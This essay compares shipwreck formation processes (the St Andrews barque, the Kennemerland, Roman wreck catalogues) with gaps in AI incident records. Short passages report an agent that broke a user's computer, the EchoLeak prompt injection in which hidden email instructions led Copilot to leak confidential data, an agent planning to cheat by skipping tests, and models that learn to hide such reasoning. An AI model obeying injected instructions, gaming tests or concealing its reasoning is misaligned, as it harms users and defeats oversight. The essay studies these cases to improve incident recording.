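# What survives of AI incidents: shipwreck evidence and the completeness of incident records

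## How events get lost between happening and being recorded

Taphonomy is the study of what happens to remains between an event and their discovery. Lyman (1994), in *What Is Taphonomy?*, credits the word to the Russian palaeontologist I. A. Efremov, who coined it in 1940 from the Greek words for burial and laws. Archaeologists later adopted it because they too see only what has survived. Taphonomic bias is a systematic difference between what existed and what people find, which arises when some things survive better than others. Which shipwrecks get examined, for example, depends on the sea, salvors and chance. Records of AI incidents, events in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, have a similar weakness. For an incident to be recorded, someone has to notice it, some trace of it has to last, and whoever holds that trace has to let others see it.

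### A barque and a computer

The *Princess Wilhelmina*, a three-masted wooden barque from Halmstad, Sweden, got into difficulties off St Andrews, Scotland, on 1 October 1912. Ferrari (1995), in *Physical, Biological and Cultural Factors Influencing the Formation, Stabilisation and Protection*, reconstructed its story from newspapers, photographs and local people's memories. The ship was carrying wood from Finland to a firm of boxmakers in Dundee when a north-easterly gale trapped it in St Andrews Bay. The anchor cable broke, the hull brushed the rocks below the castle on a falling tide, and the lifeboat took off the crew. The next tide carried the ship westward, and on the Wednesday it grounded on the West Sands. The press reported that its back had broken on the rocks, but the photographs show a hull largely intact until after it reached the sand.

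From then on, people did as much to the ship as the sea did. A local builder, Jock Spence, bought the wreck and its cargo. He planned to give his labourers a winter's work taking it apart and to sell the timber as firewood and souvenirs. He lost money. By the time he started selling the timber, the townspeople had already taken some for themselves, and his daughter remembered how awkward it was to deal with neighbours who had burnt her father's wood or made furniture from it. One heavy post became the base for an anvil in a family garage. Nobody seems to have recorded where most of the rest went.

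Some eighty years later, an archaeologist had only a single timber to examine, which shows above the sand at low tide. According to local tradition, it is part of the *Princess Wilhelmina*. Others in the town think it belongs to beach defences from the Second World War and that the wreck lies under a car park. Ferrari surveyed the spot and found a significant magnetic anomaly under the sand, which is consistent with the tradition but doesn't prove it. Only digging would settle the question, and he thought a dig was unlikely in the near future.

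An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out tasks by operating other software. In 2024, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes to the system that left the machine unusable. Buck Shlegeris described the episode on social media, which led to its use in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) as an example of how the tools an agent can use contribute to harm. The episode was more likely to be recorded because a broken computer is hard to overlook, the link to the agent was clear, and somebody was willing to describe it publicly. If the agent had weakened a security setting and left everything else running, the incident might well have gone unrecorded.

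In the last stage, researchers compile and code the recorded incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) drew 1,901 incidents from three public databases, merged duplicate entries and coded each incident by the type of risk, the AI subject, the layer of impact, and the organisation that provided or deployed the system. By this stage, four labels and some press articles are left of an event, much as a timber and a magnetic reading are left of the barque.

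### Natural and cultural processes

The archaeologist Michael Schiffer gave archaeologists the terms for what happened on the West Sands. In *Archaeological Context and Systemic Context*, Schiffer (1972) asked why there is an archaeological record at all. In his terms, an object is in its systemic context while people are still making, using or mending it, and in its archaeological context once it has dropped out of use and an archaeologist can study it. Natural processes such as waves, scour, corrosion and rot act on it along the way, and physics, chemistry and geology can usually explain them. Cultural processes are what people do to objects after their first period of use. Schiffer complained that archaeologists had studied the natural processes but left their assumptions about the cultural ones unstated.

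He later sorted the cultural processes into reuse, deposition, reclamation and disturbance. The neighbours who carried off timber from the *Princess Wilhelmina* were reclaiming it, and the post under the anvil had been reused. Salvage, the recovery from a wreck of what is worth taking, is also a cultural process. It can leave its own evidence. On the Swedish warship *Vasa*, rows of empty gun carriages suggest that salvors were there and that they came for the guns.

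The two kinds of process can be hard to tell apart on a beach. The St Andrews photographs show the bow and stern settling into the sand and water scouring a hollow around the hull while men dismantle the ship. The settling and scouring probably affected the dismantling, and the dismantling probably affected them. Ferrari concluded that he could not identify any process acting alone at any point.

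Almost no natural processes, in this sense, affect AI records. Automatic deletion comes closest because it runs without anyone looking at the contents, but a person decided how long to keep the records. Nearly all the other processes are cultural, such as a user not bothering to complain or a company keeping the results of its investigation to itself.

### What an AI incident leaves behind

To identify what is missing from incident records, we first need to define an incident. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), an intergovernmental attempt at a common vocabulary, separates incidents from hazards. In an incident, according to the OECD wording quoted by Ezell and colleagues, an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental,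 labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to an incident.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Formal reporting systems in aviation and healthcare collect near misses alongside accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, treats including near misses as one of the choices in designing an AI incident reporting system. This choice changes how many events there are to record, even before any go unrecorded. Completeness is the share of all events of a defined kind that a record contains, so it has no meaning until someone decides which events count.

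The fullest evidence of an incident is usually the transcript, the stored text of what a model was told, what it wrote and what it did in one run or conversation. A log is an automatic record of a system's activity, such as network traffic or safety flags, which exists apart from the transcript. (Ezell and colleagues use "activity log" for both together. The difference matters because one can outlast the other.)

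Without a transcript, investigators may be unable to tell why an AI system failed, as in the EchoLeak case. Security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, give away confidential data without any action by the user. They told Microsoft, which fixed the fault. Ezell and colleagues name no victim, so on their account it was a near miss. The public advisories describe what happened but omit sensitive material, so Ezell and colleagues could only offer two possible explanations. Either Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it distinguished them and complied anyway. The email, the intermediate prompts and the output might have shown which explanation was correct.

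Transcripts also have limits. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this can reveal misconduct. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the answer, and penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can produce a model that hides that reasoning. A transcript also covers only the session itself. It will not show whether a person acted on bad advice afterwards, and screenshots from an agent's browser may not show that someone accepted a data policy the week before.

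Logs can establish when something happened, on which account, and whether a safety filter reacted. They give little evidence of what the user wanted or why the model did what it did, and they contain flags only where someone thought to set them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes automated detection as necessary but not sufficient for reliably catching every incident. A safety flag whose transcript is lost, like one of the *Vasa*'s gun carriages, shows that something was there and roughly what sort of thing it was.

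News reports and the database entries people write from them can show who was harmed and which company was involved, but they tend to leave out the mechanism. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. Someone using a coarse classification could record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause.

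A company keeps a transcript or log for a set time, called the retention period, and then deletes it. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it.

### How the losses multiply

Long before anyone used the word taphonomy, the archaeologist Oscar Montelius described the general problem. Lyman opens with his remark of 1888 that "only a small part of what once existed was buried in the ground". Of that part, Montelius went on, only some escaped destruction, only some of the survivors have come to light, and little of what has come to light has been of use to science. Each stage in his chain is a filter: a process that removes some remains or records, and some kinds more than others, before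 anyone can study them. Written as a formula, the chain becomes

n = N × p1 × p2 × … × pk

where N is the true number of events, n is the number one can expect to find in the record, and each p is the chance that an event which has come through all the earlier filters also passes this one. The product of all the p's is the record's completeness, n/N.

Moderate losses at successive stages compound quickly. In an example with invented figures, 10,000 incidents occur and people notice 30% of them, leaving 3,000. Usable traces survive for half of those, leaving 1,500, and the holders of the traces disclose one in ten, leaving 150. A database that picks up 80% of the disclosures then has 120 entries and is 1.2% complete, even though only one of the four filters was severe. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) divides the path into a public database into six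 such filters and also describes the biases along the way as compounding multiplicatively.

If every kind of event is equally likely to be lost, the record gets smaller but its proportions stay the same, apart from chance variation. Similarly, Lyman argues that archaeologists often assume, frequently wrongly, that any non-human process acting on bones must have biased the remains. Chance can still leave a rare kind of event out of the record entirely. If a certain failure happened 20 times and each event had a 5% chance of being recorded, the probability that none of the 20 was recorded is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

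When some kinds of harm are more likely to be lost than others, the record also misrepresents how common each kind is. Suppose that 1,000 sudden harms and 1,000 slow ones must each pass four filters to be recorded, and that a sudden harm has an 80% chance of passing each filter while a slow one has a 40% chance. About 410 sudden harms and 26 slow ones would reach the record. The twofold difference at each filter becomes a sixteenfold difference in the record, and a reader who took the record at face value would think slow harms were rare.

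Filters of this kind can arise unintentionally. At an eighteenth-century site with cannon, an archaeologist noticed in the early 1970s that souvenir hunters were taking pottery, especially the necks of vessels. When Ferrari helped inspect the site in 1991, using the 1970 survey as a guide, the recorded concentrations of neck and shoulder pieces had gone. Counting the site's pots by their necks would now give too low a total. Press coverage can have a similar effect on records of AI incidents. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that databases built on news stories favour events that are novel, emotive or plainly harmful, and are likely to miss technical ones in which nobody dies.

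Retention periods also filter incidents unevenly, even when they apply to every conversation alike, because harms that take longer to surface are more likely to be discovered after the transcript has been deleted. If harms have the same chance of coming to light on any given day, with an average delay of m days, the share discovered within a retention period of R days is 1 − e^(−R/m). With a 30-day period, the transcript still exists at discovery in 95% of cases for harms that take 10 days on average to surface, but in 28% of cases for harms that take 90 days. The longer period for detected violations also biases the record towards misuse that a company's own checks can recognise and away from ordinary conversations that went wrong.

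### Number, kind and trend

People ask three different things of an incident record, often in the same breath, and the answers do not need the same information.

The hardest question to answer is how many events happened. It requires either the product of all the p's or a reference list, which is an independent and nearly complete count of the same events against which to check the record. Finding out what kinds of event they were requires less information. The ratio of two kinds in the record equals their true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their completeness, so a researcher can work out the proportions without knowing the total if the two kinds are about equally likely to be recorded, or if the difference in likelihood is known.

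A growing database shows that incidents are becoming more frequent only if its completeness has held steady. A rise from 100 entries a year to 200 may mean that incidents doubled, or that there were 2,000 in both years and completeness rose from 5% to 10% because more journalists were looking. Even a real increase may be due to greater exposure, meaning that an AI system is used more and so has more chances to cause harm. If use triples while incidents double, the system has become safer per use. Newspapers in St Andrews reported a change in the opposite direction. Wrecks had been regular a generation or two earlier but were rare by 1912, they said, because steamships did not depend on the wind. An archaeologist who found few wrecks from those years and attributed this to decay would be wrong about the cause.

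### Undoing a filter

In principle, dividing the number of recorded incidents by the completeness of the record corrects for the missing ones. If 120 incidents are on record and completeness is 1.2%, there were about 10,000. But if completeness is known only to lie between 0.5% and 5%, the same 120 entries are compatible with anything from 2,400 to 24,000 incidents. The method also fails when a filter removes all evidence of some kind, because there is no count to divide. This is the case for timber burned in the fireplaces of St Andrews and for transcripts that a company never stored.

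Archaeologists have argued for decades over how far real filters allow this sort of correction. Schiffer was optimistic because, on Ferrari's account of his work, formation processes have regular physical effects, so archaeologists can recognise them from their traces and correct for the bias they introduce. Critics doubted that anyone had yet found non-trivial laws of this kind. Ian Hodder and others raised the problem of equifinality, in which different processes leave indistinguishable results, as the two explanations of EchoLeak do in the public advisories. Lewis Binford objected to the idea of distortion itself. He asked whether clearing the ash from a hearth damages the evidence or is part of the behaviour that the archaeologist wants to study. The same question applies when a company decides to withhold a transcript.

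Ferrari's position lies in between and seems the most defensible. He thought that processes leave enough regularity for an archaeologist to recognise their influence and refine a conclusion, but that the precision with which this influence can be measured varies from case to case. His best evidence was the barque. He learned that casual theft had stripped it from newspapers, photographs and Spence's daughter, not from the remains in the sand. He asked whether an archaeologist without such documents could do more than acknowledge that people may have taken things. Anyone who knows that an AI record has passed through a filter faces the same difficulty. The wrecks and the AI cases can help to settle when that knowledge is enough to undo the filter's effects, and when it shows only that something is missing.

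## The Kennemerland: what the sea and the salvors left

The *Kennemerland*, an armed merchant ship of the Dutch East India Company, left Texel in the Netherlands on 14 December 1664, bound for Batavia, now Jakarta. War with England was close, so it took the long route north of Scotland to avoid English warships in the Channel. It was running before a southerly gale on 20 December when it struck Stoura Stack, a rock at the southern entrance to the harbour of the Out Skerries, a small island group east of the Shetland mainland. According to Canmore's *Kennemerland* (2012), an entry in Scotland's national record of archaeological sites, the ship had a complement of 200. Three men survived, thrown ashore from high in the rigging.

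The islanders salvaged what they could, but agents of the Earl of Morton, who claimed the wreck as Vice-Admiral of Orkney and Shetland, seized most of it. Charles II then had the Exchequer in Edinburgh dispute the claim. Morton lost the goods and his office, and the king gave the right of salvage to the Earl of Kincardine. *Kennemerland, Out Skerries, Shetland* (James and Evans, 2014), a report on a later diving survey, adds that the laird of Shetland dragged the seabed with grapnels and hooks and recovered chests of coins. A Shetlander called William Irvine also dived on the wreck in the early eighteenth century. It is unclear how much they all took. Canmore describes the islanders' salvage as considerable in one note and as presumably limited in another. The legal dispute produced an inventory of what people thought the ship had been carrying.

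Divers from Aston University found the wreck in 1971. Keith Muckelroy, an archaeologist who joined the work in 1973, used it to develop a general account of how a ship becomes an archaeological site. He presented the account in a 1976 paper, *The Integration of Historical and Archaeological Data Concerning an Historic Wreck Site*, and in his book *Maritime Archaeology* (1978).

### Filters and scrambling devices

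Muckelroy treated a shipwreck as a system. A ship and its contents go in, and what archaeologists find on the seabed comes out. In between, what he called extracting filters remove some of the material, and scrambling devices move the rest around. He considered the environment of the site the only outside influence on the system.

The wrecking itself was the first filter on what survived. When the *Kennemerland* hit the stack, its bottom split open and the heaviest things fell out, including anchors, iron shot, yellow Dutch bricks and lead ingots. Divers later raised 119 of the ingots, which weighed just over 140 kilograms each and about 17 tonnes in total. The rest of the ship drifted north into the channel, breaking up as it went and leaving debris across about 500 metres of seabed. Anything buoyant could float away. Most of the wood, leather and rope that survived probably came from the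 bilges, the lowest part of the hull, where it had already soaked up enough water to sink.

Salvage is the second and more selective filter. Salvors want valuable things they can reach, so they took the coin chests and left the bricks. An estimate of the cargo's value based only on what remains on the seabed would be far too low.

The third filter is the decay of perishable materials. Excavators found no coherent part of the *Kennemerland*'s hull. The only timbers still joined were two pieces nailed together, probably a plank and some of the sheathing that protected it from shipworm. Most iron objects had corroded away or survived only as hollow moulds.

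Waves, currents and shifting gravel then rearrange what the filters have left. On a busy coast they also mix in objects from other sources. Four more ships were wrecked in the same area between 1888 and 1912, and the wreckage of one of them, the *Advena*, lies on top of part of the site. One excavation area, under the shipping channel, contained so much modern rubbish that its finds were of limited use as evidence.

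Filters and scrambling devices call for different remedies. Scrambled material is still on the site, so archaeologists can plot where everything lies and work out how it got there. The *Kennemerland*'s ballast marks the place where it struck, and the trail of cannon and lighter objects to the north shows which way it drifted. A local rhyme gives the same account: "on Stoura Stack she broke her back, and into the voe she ca'". (A voe is a narrow inlet.) But plotting cannot recover what a filter has removed. For that, archaeologists need evidence from outside the site, as with the barque at St Andrews. For the *Kennemerland*, Muckelroy had the records of the dispute over the salvage. Similarly, a researcher with the original documents can correct an AI incident entered under the wrong date or company, but not one that nobody reported, because it has no entry.

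Neither remedy worked completely on the *Kennemerland*. Two cannon lie near Old Man Stack, east of the channel, but their position alone can't establish whether they came from the ship. They could have if the ship struck within about an hour of low water, when the current would have carried wreckage in that direction. At any other state of the tide, the current would have carried the wreckage elsewhere, and the cannon would be unrelated to the wreck.

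The inventory had gaps too. One lump from the seabed contained cheap jewellery, thimbles, bone dice, silver coins and tobacco boxes, in quantities that suggest illegal private trading. Smugglers are unlikely to declare their goods, so the wreck probably contained items that the documents leave out.

Material continued to go missing after the archaeologists arrived. Divers raised another lead ingot in the 1980s and noticed an unusual stamp on it, but someone stole it from the Shetland Museum before anyone had weighed it accurately. Five objects recovered in 1978 went unrecognised until two researchers identified them years later as the heads of early golf clubs. The excavators had also missed some of the lead. In 2014 a diver clearing loose sediment from an anchor to photograph it uncovered an ingot, and the team then found ten more nearby. The same team could not find several cannon that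 earlier divers had mapped, possibly because thick kelp covered them.

### Burial, corrosion and shipworm

Wood survives underwater if the organisms that eat it can't reach it. The shipworm, *Teredo navalis*, is a clam that bores through timber. The gribble, a small crustacean, attacks wood from the surface. Both need oxygen, as do the fungi and many of the bacteria that cause rot. Fine sediment contains very little oxygen below its top layer, because oxygen moves slowly through the wet grains and microbes use it up. Some bacteria can attack wood without oxygen, but they work so slowly that a buried timber can keep its shape for centuries.

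A warship of Oliver Cromwell's navy that sank off Duart Point, on the Scottish island of Mull, in September 1653 shows how much burial matters to preservation. *A Cromwellian Warship wrecked off Duart Castle, Mull, Scotland, in 1653* (Martin 2017) describes a carved wooden cherub that sand had covered soon after the ship went down. Divers who visited in 1991 did not see it, but by 1992 the sand had dropped and exposed one wing. Barnacles no more than about six months old had settled on that wing, while the wing still under the sand was pristine after 339 years. The sand had also been holding together a small wooden keg next to the cherub, and once the keg's top was exposed, the current carried off its upper staves. Martin thought that the cherub, if left alone, would have washed into deep water and soon been destroyed.

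Martin's team saw how this happens in August 1993, when very high tides coincided with several days of strong north-westerly wind. Waves stirred up sand in the shallows of the neighbouring bay, and the ebbing tide carried it across the wreck. Visibility fell suddenly from about eight metres to two. When the weather improved, the divers found a patch of wreckage about four metres square that the sea had uncovered, including fine panelling and part of a wooden lantern. Most of it had probably been under the sand since shortly after the wreck, but dead barnacles on a few pieces showed that the sea had exposed and reburied them at least once before. Objects that have escaped decay for three centuries can therefore still be lost in a storm.

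Iron corrodes in seawater, and the products of corrosion cement sand, shells and stones around it into a hard crust called concretion. The metal inside may disappear completely, leaving a hollow in the shape of the lost object. A large hammerhead from the *Kennemerland* survived in this way, along with part of its wooden handle. Concretion can also protect other things it traps, and lumps from the same wreck contained 68 whole plum stones. When different metals touch in seawater, they form an electrical cell in which one corrodes faster and protects the other, so an object's survival can depend on what it landed against.

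Wood survives better in water that is too fresh for shipworm. The open North Sea has about 35 grams of salt per kilogram of water, compared with five or six in the northern Baltic. The *Vasa*, which sank in Stockholm harbour on its first voyage in 1628, was therefore safe from shipworm, and it also settled into soft mud with little oxygen. When a salvage team raised it in 1961, the hull was nearly complete. Its gun carriages were empty because divers working from a bell had taken most of the guns in the 1660s, around the time that the *Kennemerland* sank. The condition of the hull is no guide to how many guns should remain, because it depends on the sea and not on what salvors removed.

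### Comparing twenty wrecks

Muckelroy wanted to know whether he could predict a wreck's condition from its surroundings. In a 1977 study, which he developed in his book, he compared 20 wooden wrecks around the British Isles. He recorded each site's environmental features and sorted the wrecks into five classes.

| Class | What survives |
|---|---|
| 1 | A coherent, well-preserved ship |
| 2 | A nearly coherent ship, with materials of all types |
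| 3 | No visible structure, but a fair amount of organic material and a wide range of objects |
| 4 | No organic material, but a wide range of objects |
| 5 | Only the most durable objects, such as heavy metal and stone |

He put the *Kennemerland* in class 3. He then tested statistically which environmental features went with good or bad preservation, and the type of sediment stood out. The best-preserved wrecks were often in fine sediment, which can bury a hull before much of it decays. The other main feature was the topography of the seabed according to Ferrari, but fetch, the distance of open water over which wind can raise waves, according to more recent researchers. Both make physical sense, since an uneven, rocky bottom makes burial less likely and a longer fetch allows bigger waves.

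Twenty wrecks is a small sample to divide among five classes, and with several environmental features to choose from, some will appear to matter by chance. Muckelroy acknowledged weaknesses in the work and insisted that others test it. In 1977 Jeremy Green tested it on three more sites and found that deposits differed in apparently similar environments. But Green called his own analysis superficial, and Ferrari thought that nobody had yet tested Muckelroy's work thoroughly.

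Sonar made a much larger comparison possible. Between 2015 and 2019, survey ships mapped 549 wrecks in the North and Baltic Seas, and researchers sorted 452 of them into four classes, from coherent ships to disordered scatters. They excluded the other 97 because people were known to have disturbed them or because the remains were not clearly those of a ship. Their best model used depth, salinity, the intensity of bottom fishing and the year of sinking. It put 54% of wrecks in the right class, although the researchers knew the year for only 170 of them. A model without the year was right 40% of the time, little better than the 35% they would have got by assigning all 452 wrecks to the most common class.

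Sediment, the most important factor in Muckelroy's comparison, did not significantly improve these predictions. This doesn't show that he was wrong. Most of the wrecks were on sand, so there was little variation to detect, and the seabed maps were too coarse to show conditions at each one. The wrecks were also younger than many of his, having sunk between 1801 and 2003. Still, the weak results suggest that a few facts about a wreck's surroundings only partly predict its condition.

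### Rates of change and human choices

Muckelroy's model describes which processes act on a wreck, but not how fast. In 1999 Ingrid Ward, Piers Larcombe and Peter Veth added rates of change to the model, particularly through the sediment budget, which is the net rate at which a site gains or loses sediment. A wreck alters its own sediment budget because water speeds up as it flows around the hull and can dig out the seabed there, a process called scour. Scour can expose one part of a wreck while sediment buries another. Exposure and burial affect how much oxygen reaches the remains and how quickly metal corrodes.

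The speed of these changes varies greatly between sites. Majcher, Quinn and colleagues, in *Spatial and temporal variability in geomorphic change at tidally influenced shipwreck sites*, used repeated sonar surveys to measure the seabed around ten metal ships that sank in the Irish Sea between 1875 and 1918. Some surveys were years apart, and others were a week apart, before and after a storm and a spring tide. Where the seabed was mostly sand, it had changed significantly over every interval, even a single week, but where it was a mixture of grain sizes, they detected almost no change beyond the measurement error of 30 centimetres either way. Wrecks in similar seas could therefore differ greatly in stability.

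Small differences in the yearly rate of destruction have large effects over centuries. Suppose a wooden object has a 0.1% chance each year of being uncovered and destroyed. Its chance of lasting 339 years, as the Duart Point cherub did, is 0.999^339, or about 71%. If the yearly chance is 1%, the result is about 3%. These rates are invented, but they show why we need to know how often a process occurs as well as whether it does. A diver who visits once and finds the sand undisturbed would struggle to tell which rate applies.

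In 1985, Donald Keith and Joe Simmons also questioned Muckelroy's assumption that people do little to scramble wrecks underwater. Ferrari and a colleague, Jonathan Adams, argued that archaeologists had to consider burrowing animals, which can move material between layers. When excavation of the *Kennemerland* resumed in the 1980s, for example, the team noted extensive disturbance by crabs.

Martin Gibbs revised the human side of the model in 2006, treating salvage as planned behaviour. A crew may throw guns overboard to save a ship, survivors may strip it for food and shelter, and professional salvors may return years later with better equipment. Their choices depend on what they need, what they know about the cargo and what they can lift. Salvors can also make mistakes. At Duart Point, Colin Martin describes a gun lying about seven metres from the edge of the wreck, where early salvors had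 apparently dropped it.

This makes salvage harder to predict from the environment than decay. Deep water may keep out salvors using hooks and diving bells, but it may not stop a modern company with a crane. Scrap dealers have removed whole steel warships from the floor of the Java Sea. To estimate what salvors took, archaeologists need to know the prices, equipment and ownership at the time. For the *Kennemerland*, some of this information survives because an earl and a king went to court over the proceeds.

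Muckelroy's model is most reliable for broad contrasts between sites. A wooden ship that sinks into fine mud in sheltered water is much more likely to keep its hull than one that breaks up on exposed rock. The model is less useful for predicting what will survive at a particular site, where a few centimetres can be decisive. Near the stern of the Duart Point ship, excavators found part of a binnacle, the cabinet that housed the compasses. It had originally been about 30 centimetres deep, but only the bottom 12 centimetres had survived in the seabed, with tool marks still visible on the planks. The rest had extended into the moving sediment and was gone. Next to the binnacle, a badly worn beam from the stern rested on a barrel end that had hardly a mark on it.

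The comparison is also limited because all 20 of Muckelroy's ships left enough for somebody to find, and a larger sample of known wrecks would have the same limit. As Martin points out, the sea can break up and scatter a ship so thoroughly that it effectively ceases to exist. Muckelroy's five classes do not include such ships, and nobody can work out how many there were from known wrecks alone.

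## Roman wrecks and the cargoes that leave no trace

Historians of the Roman economy have nevertheless used known wrecks to estimate how trade rose and fell. Most took their figures from the archaeologist A. J. Parker's catalogue, *Ancient Shipwrecks of the Mediterranean and the Roman Provinces* (1992). It lists 1,259 sites from before AD 1500, 1,189 of them in the Mediterranean region. The aqualung, introduced in the 1940s, made a list of this size possible. Divers and others found more than 900 of the sites in less than 40 years.

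Parker drew on every source he could find, from excavation reports to gossip. Informants often concealed the location of a wreck, either to prevent looting or to cover it up. For 308 of the Mediterranean sites, about one in four, he knew neither the depth nor the condition of the remains. He also had to decide what to count as a wreck, since a scatter of jars might be rubbish from an anchorage. When archaeologists doubted a site, he sometimes sided with experienced divers, because further investigation usually confirmed that such sites were wrecks.

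### The curve of wrecks per century

Parker plotted each wreck at the midpoint between the earliest and latest years in which the ship could have sunk. On his graph, the number of wrecks per century climbs gradually from about 600 BC and steeply after 200 BC, peaking in the first century BC. It is slightly lower in the first century AD, lower again in the second, and falls sharply in the third. It recovers a little in the sixth century, but never returns to that level before 1500.

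Historians had few alternatives, because no trade statistics survive for the ancient Mediterranean as a whole and what ancient authors wrote about commerce is hard to use. Wrecks also seem to avoid the bias that comes from people choosing what to put in graves, since a ship sinks with whatever it is carrying. Parker thought wrecks were mostly a representative sample of the ships that sailed. The historian Keith Hopkins used an early version of the graph in 1980 to illustrate changes in trade, and many others followed him.

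Their reasoning depends on a chain of chances like the one Montelius described:

wrecks in the catalogue = voyages × chance of sinking × chance of leaving something visible × chance that someone finds and reports it

The curve has the same shape as the number of voyages over time only if the product of the three chances stayed constant, which Parker did not assume. He attributed the large number of Roman wrecks partly to real trade, such as shipping wine to Gaul and food to Rome, and partly to cargoes of pottery jars, roof tiles and marble, which last well on the seabed.

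### Spreading the dates

Part of the curve's shape came from how Parker handled dates. He could date 76 of the Mediterranean wrecks only as "Roman", which he took to mean between 150 BC and AD 400. The mid-point of that range is AD 125, so he counted all 76 in the second century AD.

Andrew Wilson, an archaeologist at Oxford, redrew the graph in a chapter of *Maritime Archaeology and Ancient Trade in the Mediterranean* (Robinson and Wilson, 2011). He assumed that a ship was equally likely to have sunk in any year of its range, and gave each century a fraction of the wreck:

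share of a wreck in a century = years of its range that fall in that century ÷ total years in its range

A wreck dated between 75 BC and AD 25 therefore counts as three quarters of a wreck in the first century BC and one quarter in the first century AD. A "Roman" wreck has a range of 550 years, so it counts as 50/550, or 0.09, in the second century BC and 100/550, or 0.18, in each of the next five centuries. The 76 "Roman" wrecks add about 14 to the second century AD instead of 76.

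This moved the peak from the first century BC to the first century AD and made the second-century column less than half as tall as the first-century one. Wilson then added wrecks that Julia Strauss had collected for the Oxford Roman Economy Project, which brought the total to 1,646. With these included, the second and third centuries each had less than a third as many wrecks as the first.

Spreading puts fractions of wrecks into centuries when perhaps no ship of that kind sank. Wilson's graph of 87 wrecks with stone cargoes has a noticeable column for the fourth century AD, but that column consists almost entirely of fractions of vaguely dated "Roman" wrecks. Removing the vaguely dated wrecks left 42 datable to within a century, and very little in the fourth century. He also redrew the main curve using only the 1,062 wrecks datable to within a century, and its basic shape hardly changed.

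Reinfeld (2022), in *The Maritime Trade Network of Lycia*, instead counted a wreck once in every century in which it could have sunk. Under this rule a wreck dated only as "Roman" would count six times, which exaggerates the vaguely dated periods. But her graph, based on a dataset of more than 2,000 entries, also peaks in the first century AD, so the later peak is unlikely to be a side effect of Wilson's method.

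The new curve showed such a steep fall in the second century that it was harder to accept as a history of trade. Finds on land show no such downturn. The Romans were investing heavily in Portus, the harbour that served Rome, and from about AD 90 potteries in what is now Tunisia exported large quantities of red tableware. When Wilson divided the wrecks into half-centuries, the fall started before AD 150, earlier than the Antonine Plague, an epidemic that began in the 160s.

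### Jars, sacks and barrels

The amphora, a two-handled pottery jar, was for centuries the usual container for shipping wine, oil and fish sauce. When a ship full of amphorae sinks, its exposed timbers rot or scatter, but the jars stay in a mound that divers can recognise, and the planks underneath may survive. A ship that sank off Albenga, in north-west Italy, in about 100–80 BC was carrying between 11,500 and 13,000 wine jars, as well as hazelnuts and grain, probably in sacks on top of the jars. If it had carried only the sacks, probably nobody would have noticed the wreck.

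Cloth, grain and slaves leave little for a diver to see. The largest ships that carried grain to Rome may have been 1,000 tons or more, but archaeologists have not found their wrecks. Reinfeld describes a similar gap for Lycia, on the south-west coast of Turkey. According to ancient sources, its exports included cedar wood, ham, goat hair for ropes, gilded sandals, and panthers for the amphitheatres. Almost none of this has survived. The purple dye industry is an exception, because dye-makers left large heaps of sea-snail shells on land.

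Wine could disappear from the record too, once merchants put it in wooden barrels. The barrel, probably a Celtic invention, holds more for its weight than an amphora, stacks more efficiently and is easier to move on land. Writers mention barrels from the second half of the first century BC, and Roman carvings show them over the next three centuries, particularly in Gaul, Germany and Britain. By about AD 300, officials in Rome charged by the barrel for handling wine brought down the Tiber, and their list of charges does not mention amphorae.

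Some barrels have survived on land because people reused them to line wells. At sea they usually rot, and many had wooden hoops, so there may be no metal left either. One second-century wreck, at Port-Vendres in southern France, contained what may be iron barrel hoops.

A change of container can therefore look like a fall in trade. Suppose 1,000 wine ships sink in each of two centuries, and divers find 10% of those carrying jars but only 1% of those carrying barrels. If every ship carries jars in the first century and half of them carry barrels in the second, the catalogue will list 100 wrecks for the first and 55 for the second. Records of AI incidents could show a similar false decline if harms moved from public websites, where journalists can see them, to private company systems.

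Barrels are unlikely to explain all of the second-century fall. Suppose the same number of ships sank in both centuries and those carrying barrels left no trace. For known wrecks to fall by more than two thirds, more than two thirds of the cargoes that would once have been visible must have switched to barrels. But amphorae remained common in the Mediterranean until the sixth or seventh century. Wilson suggested barrels as one of several causes. He did not adjust the graph for them, and could not have done so without knowing what share of wine travelled in barrels.

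Cargoes of stone offer a partial check, because stone stays visible whatever containers were in use. Wrecks carrying stone become more common through the first two centuries AD and peak in the third, when the main curve is already low. This pattern fits the finds of imported marble on land much better than the main curve does. But some of the rise in stone wrecks may be due to riskier routes. Ben Russell, who studied these wrecks, pointed out that builders in Italy increasingly wanted coloured marble from the eastern Mediterranean. Ships bringing it had to cross dangerous waters off Sicily and southern Italy, while ships carrying Italian marble down the coast to Rome did not.

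Evidence from land supports the curve for the seventh and eighth centuries. Wrecks become very scarce after AD 700, and imported pottery also becomes rare in the western and central Mediterranean. Rome's tableware in the eighth century came from no more than 30 miles away. Trade did fall, although barrels may have made the drop look more sudden in the wreck record than it was.

### Where people have looked

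Even a visible wreck goes unrecorded until someone finds it. Italy, France and Spain account for 844 of Parker's 1,259 sites (67%), while Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt together account for 25 (2%). Parker divided the Mediterranean and Black Sea into one-degree squares of latitude and longitude. He had at least one wreck in 159 squares and none in at least 261 others that contained coast or nearby sea. He attributed much of the unevenness to amateur divers, who were numerous off Catalonia, Provence and Liguria and rare off Morocco. Albania restricted diving. Thirty years later, Reinfeld still found the highest density of wrecks off southern France, western Italy and Croatia, all popular for diving holidays.

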